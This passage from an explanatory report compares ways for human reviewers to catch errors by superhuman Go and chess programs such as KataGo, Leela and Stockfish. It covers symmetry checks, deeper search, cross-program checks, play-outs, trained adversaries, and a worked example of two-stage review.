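| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but 0.03 per cent of 400,000 positions is about 120. The recommended-move check is the most useful for reviewing moves because it can expose a blunder directly. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning. After the move was played, the estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate.

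Fluri and colleagues repeated this check with different search budgets:

| Leela's visits | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 800 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1,600 | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% |
| 3,200 | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The first hundred visits remove most of the contradictions. Further search removes them more slowly. Increasing it eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, cuts their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

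Testing random positions is an inefficient way to find the worst contradictions, so Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions with the largest contradictions, combines and alters them, and tests the results. With Leela at 1,600 visits, the algorithm found differences above 0.5 in 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the positions it tried, compared with 0.05 per cent of random positions. All their chess experiments together took 73.5 GPU-days, far less than training the cyclic adversary required.

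Later research on Stockfish suggests caution in interpreting these failures. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues reproduced the results of an earlier study, which had found many contradictions when Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves deep. They found far fewer when they used 21,000 positions from real games and searched 20 half-moves deep. With a tolerance above 0.3 pawns, one symmetry check failed in almost none of these positions.

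Martin and colleagues also found that a contradiction could appear at one depth, vanish at the next and return later. In a sample of 200 positions, it always disappeared for good once the search was deep enough. Most contradictions arose because mirroring the board changes the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves, which affects the lines it examines. They therefore call the contradictions a feature of the search, not a bug. That is fair to Stockfish's programmers, who have no faulty code to fix, but for a reviewer who relies on the evaluation at a given depth, a large contradiction still means that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong.

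In *Beyond Accuracy*, which tested language models, some models refused to evaluate so many rotated boards that the average difference was based on as few as 32 of 500 pairs, which hid most of the failures. The paper recommends reporting the share of consistent pairs as well as the average. Apart from the top two places, the models ranked the same for consistency on the other tests as for agreement with Stockfish. But Fluri and colleagues found that the consistency of superhuman chess programs doesn't necessarily match their strength, so a consistency score is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

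All these checks have trouble detecting errors that a program makes consistently. Rotating the board leaves a ring intact, so KataGo would probably overrate it in both orientations. The recommended-move check would also flag nothing for most of a ring game, since KataGo's estimate often reverses only one move before the capture, long after the move that lost the game. A better check would compare a complete ring with a broken one, as Wang and colleagues did, but they could design it only because they already knew about rings.

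### Asking a stronger examiner

A reviewer can also have the program re-examine its moves with a larger search budget and look at those where it now prefers a different move. This is easy to do and catches many errors, as the endgame results show. It fails if the program misjudges the position even with the larger budget. KataGo still chose losing moves in ring positions with a billion visits. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a similar failure in a famously difficult chess puzzle, where Leela missed a forced checkmate after searching 60 million positions. Of these, 92.5 per cent followed a single wrong move.

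More search can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on 22 Go endgame puzzles. In each, White is to move and can win by half a point, so the smallest mistake loses the game. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58 per cent of the puzzles without search and in 74 per cent with 100 visits. Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. The success rate rose, then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo began choosing a winning move at about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one with more, because its evaluations barely distinguished winning moves from losing ones.

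This evidence is a good reason not to assume that the largest search is correct, although the sample is small and half-point endgames are unusually delicate. A reviewer could instead compare the program's choices at several search budgets and examine any position where the choice keeps changing.

An examiner can also raise false alarms. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo with 1,000 visits to judge other players, and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points. By this measure, AI players erred on 21 per cent of their moves and human professionals on 5 per cent. The AI players were mostly giving up a few points to secure games they were already winning. In games that were still close, the AI error rate was 2.1 per cent, less than half the human rate. A reviewer looking for errors that lose games should therefore check the change in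 winning chances, as Lan and colleagues did, rather than the points lost.

Checking with a different program may help reviewers find more errors than a longer search with the same one. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared two chess programs with very different networks on endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made errors in 1.47 per cent of winning positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, while Leela made errors in 1.32 per cent of winning positions and 1.07 per cent of drawn ones. Each program got some positions right that the other got wrong. The paper doesn't report how many errors the two programs shared, the figure a reviewer would most need.

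Some of Stockfish's errors would have been easy for a person to spot. In winning positions with a queen and a rook against a lone pawn, 87 per cent of its errors came when the pawn was under attack. Sadmine and colleagues note that human players rarely miss the chance to capture a last pawn.

Programs with similar designs and training are less useful as checks on each other. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge rings, so using either to check KataGo's judgement of a ring would often produce the same mistake. A traditional program without a network, like the verifier in the NoGo test, avoids this problem, but in Go such programs are much weaker and would make many mistakes of their own.

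### Playing the line out

If a reviewer and a program disagree about who is winning, they can play on until the rules decide the result. This needs no evaluation of the final position and completely settles disputes about premature passing.

The result of a play-out depends on who plays the attacking side. If KataGo plays both sides of a ring position, the attacking side may also rate the ring as safe and never try to capture it. The defending side could then win, which would appear to confirm KataGo's mistake. The attacker should be a player who will try to capture the ring, such as the reviewer who raised the objection or an adversary trained to carry out the attack.

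Husna and Müller tested KataGo against the ideal opponent, an exact solver that punishes every error. KataGo started from endgames it could win and searched with 500 visits per move. It kept the win in 90.8 per cent of games on one set of positions and in all games on another. The first set came from perfectly played games, and KataGo had chosen a winning move in those positions 98 per cent of the time with only 100 visits. Playing out the whole line is a harder test because one error at any point loses the game.

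A play-out with imperfect players on both sides is weaker evidence, since the loser may have made a mistake later in the game. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) examines this problem in chess openings, where the results also depend on the players' strength. One of its experiments used 30 games for each of 60 test conditions. If a player wins 15 of 30 games, the true win rate could be anywhere from 31 to 69 per cent, so a few play-outs can confirm a clear loss but not a small disadvantage.

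A single play-out, even a decisive one, isn't enough to identify which move was the mistake. To find it, the reviewer can play the game out again from its middle position, see who wins, and keep halving the stretch that must contain the error. For a game of 300 moves, this takes about nine rounds if the advantage changed hands only once and each round gives a reliable result.

### Using adversaries to find weaknesses

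A reviewer can apply the other aids to existing moves, but a trained adversary creates new games. It can therefore expose a weakness that would almost never come up in ordinary play, as it did with rings.

An adversary is a poor tool for checking a particular move. It needs a long training run and tends to find whichever weakness it reaches first. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, that weakness was always some kind of ring. A failed attack is also weak evidence that no weakness exists, since a longer run might have succeeded.

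Once an adversary has exposed a weakness, reviewers can find it in other games much more easily. For example, because people know that KataGo misjudges rings of stones, a simple program can search all its games for large rings and show those positions to a reviewer. The search takes almost no computation, but it would not find gift attacks or any weakness still unknown.

### A worked review

An invented example shows what a reviewer gains and loses by using a check first. Suppose a program has played 10,000 moves, of which 50 are losing errors and 9,950 are sound. The reviewer recognises 70 per cent of the errors, as the amateurs did when they judged moves chosen with search, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound moves. The 5 per cent is a guess, because Lan and colleagues did not report a false-alarm rate.

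Working alone, the reviewer flags 70% of the 50 errors (35) and 5% of the 9,950 sound moves (about 498), so only about one flagged move in 15 is an error.

Suppose an automatic check goes first and passes the reviewer 60 per cent of the errors and 2 per cent of the sound moves, which comes to 30 errors and 199 sound moves. If the two stages err independently, the reviewer flags 0.70 × 30 = 21 of the errors and 0.05 × 199 ≈ 10 of the sound moves.

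| | Reviewer alone | Check first, then reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the reviewer looks at | 10,000 | 229 |
| Alarms | about 530 | about 31 |
| Alarms that are right | 35 (7%) | 21 (68%) |
| Errors missed | 15 | 29 |

The check saves the reviewer nearly all the work and makes the alarms far more trustworthy, but it almost doubles the number of missed errors. Of the 29 missed errors, the check drops 20 and the reviewer fails to recognise the other 9. The method is much better suited to collecting genuine errors for study than to catching every losing move.

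The alarms also become less reliable as errors become rarer. If the 10,000 moves contained 5 errors instead of 50, the two stages would produce about 12 alarms, of which 2 would be right.

In practice, the two stages probably don't err independently. The reviewer can recognise 35 of the 50 errors. If the 30 errors that the check passes on are all among those 35, the reviewer catches all 30. If they include all 15 that the reviewer can't recognise, the reviewer catches only 15 of the 50. A check based on deeper search may be closer to the second case, because it finds errors that depend on long calculation. It would also drop the ring errors, which the reviewer might have recognised at once.

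False alarms can do even more damage. The check and the reviewer may both wrongly flag the same strange but sound moves, and a reviewer who knows that the check has flagged a move may be more likely to call it an error. If the reviewer wrongly flags 25 per cent of the 199 sound moves instead of 5 per cent, there are about 71 alarms, and only 21 are right. Mixing in unflagged moves, without telling the reviewer which are which, would reduce the effect of suspicion.

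A second check helps if it misses different errors from the first. If it has the same success rates and errs independently, a reviewer who sees every move flagged by either check looks at about 436 moves and raises about 49 alarms, of which 29 are right. Missed errors fall from 29 to 21. A second check that misses the same errors as the first adds nothing except perhaps more false alarms. Sampling the unflagged moves at random is much less productive. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two errors, and the reviewer would raise about 50 false alarms while looking for them.

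A researcher could use endgame tables to replace the invented rates with measured ones. They could show reviewers a mix of known errors and sound moves, then count how many errors the reviewers recognise and how many sound moves they wrongly call errors. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) similarly used the tables to label errors in a large collection of human games. Even the world's best players sometimes misplay these simple-looking positions, so the positions would be a demanding test for reviewers too.
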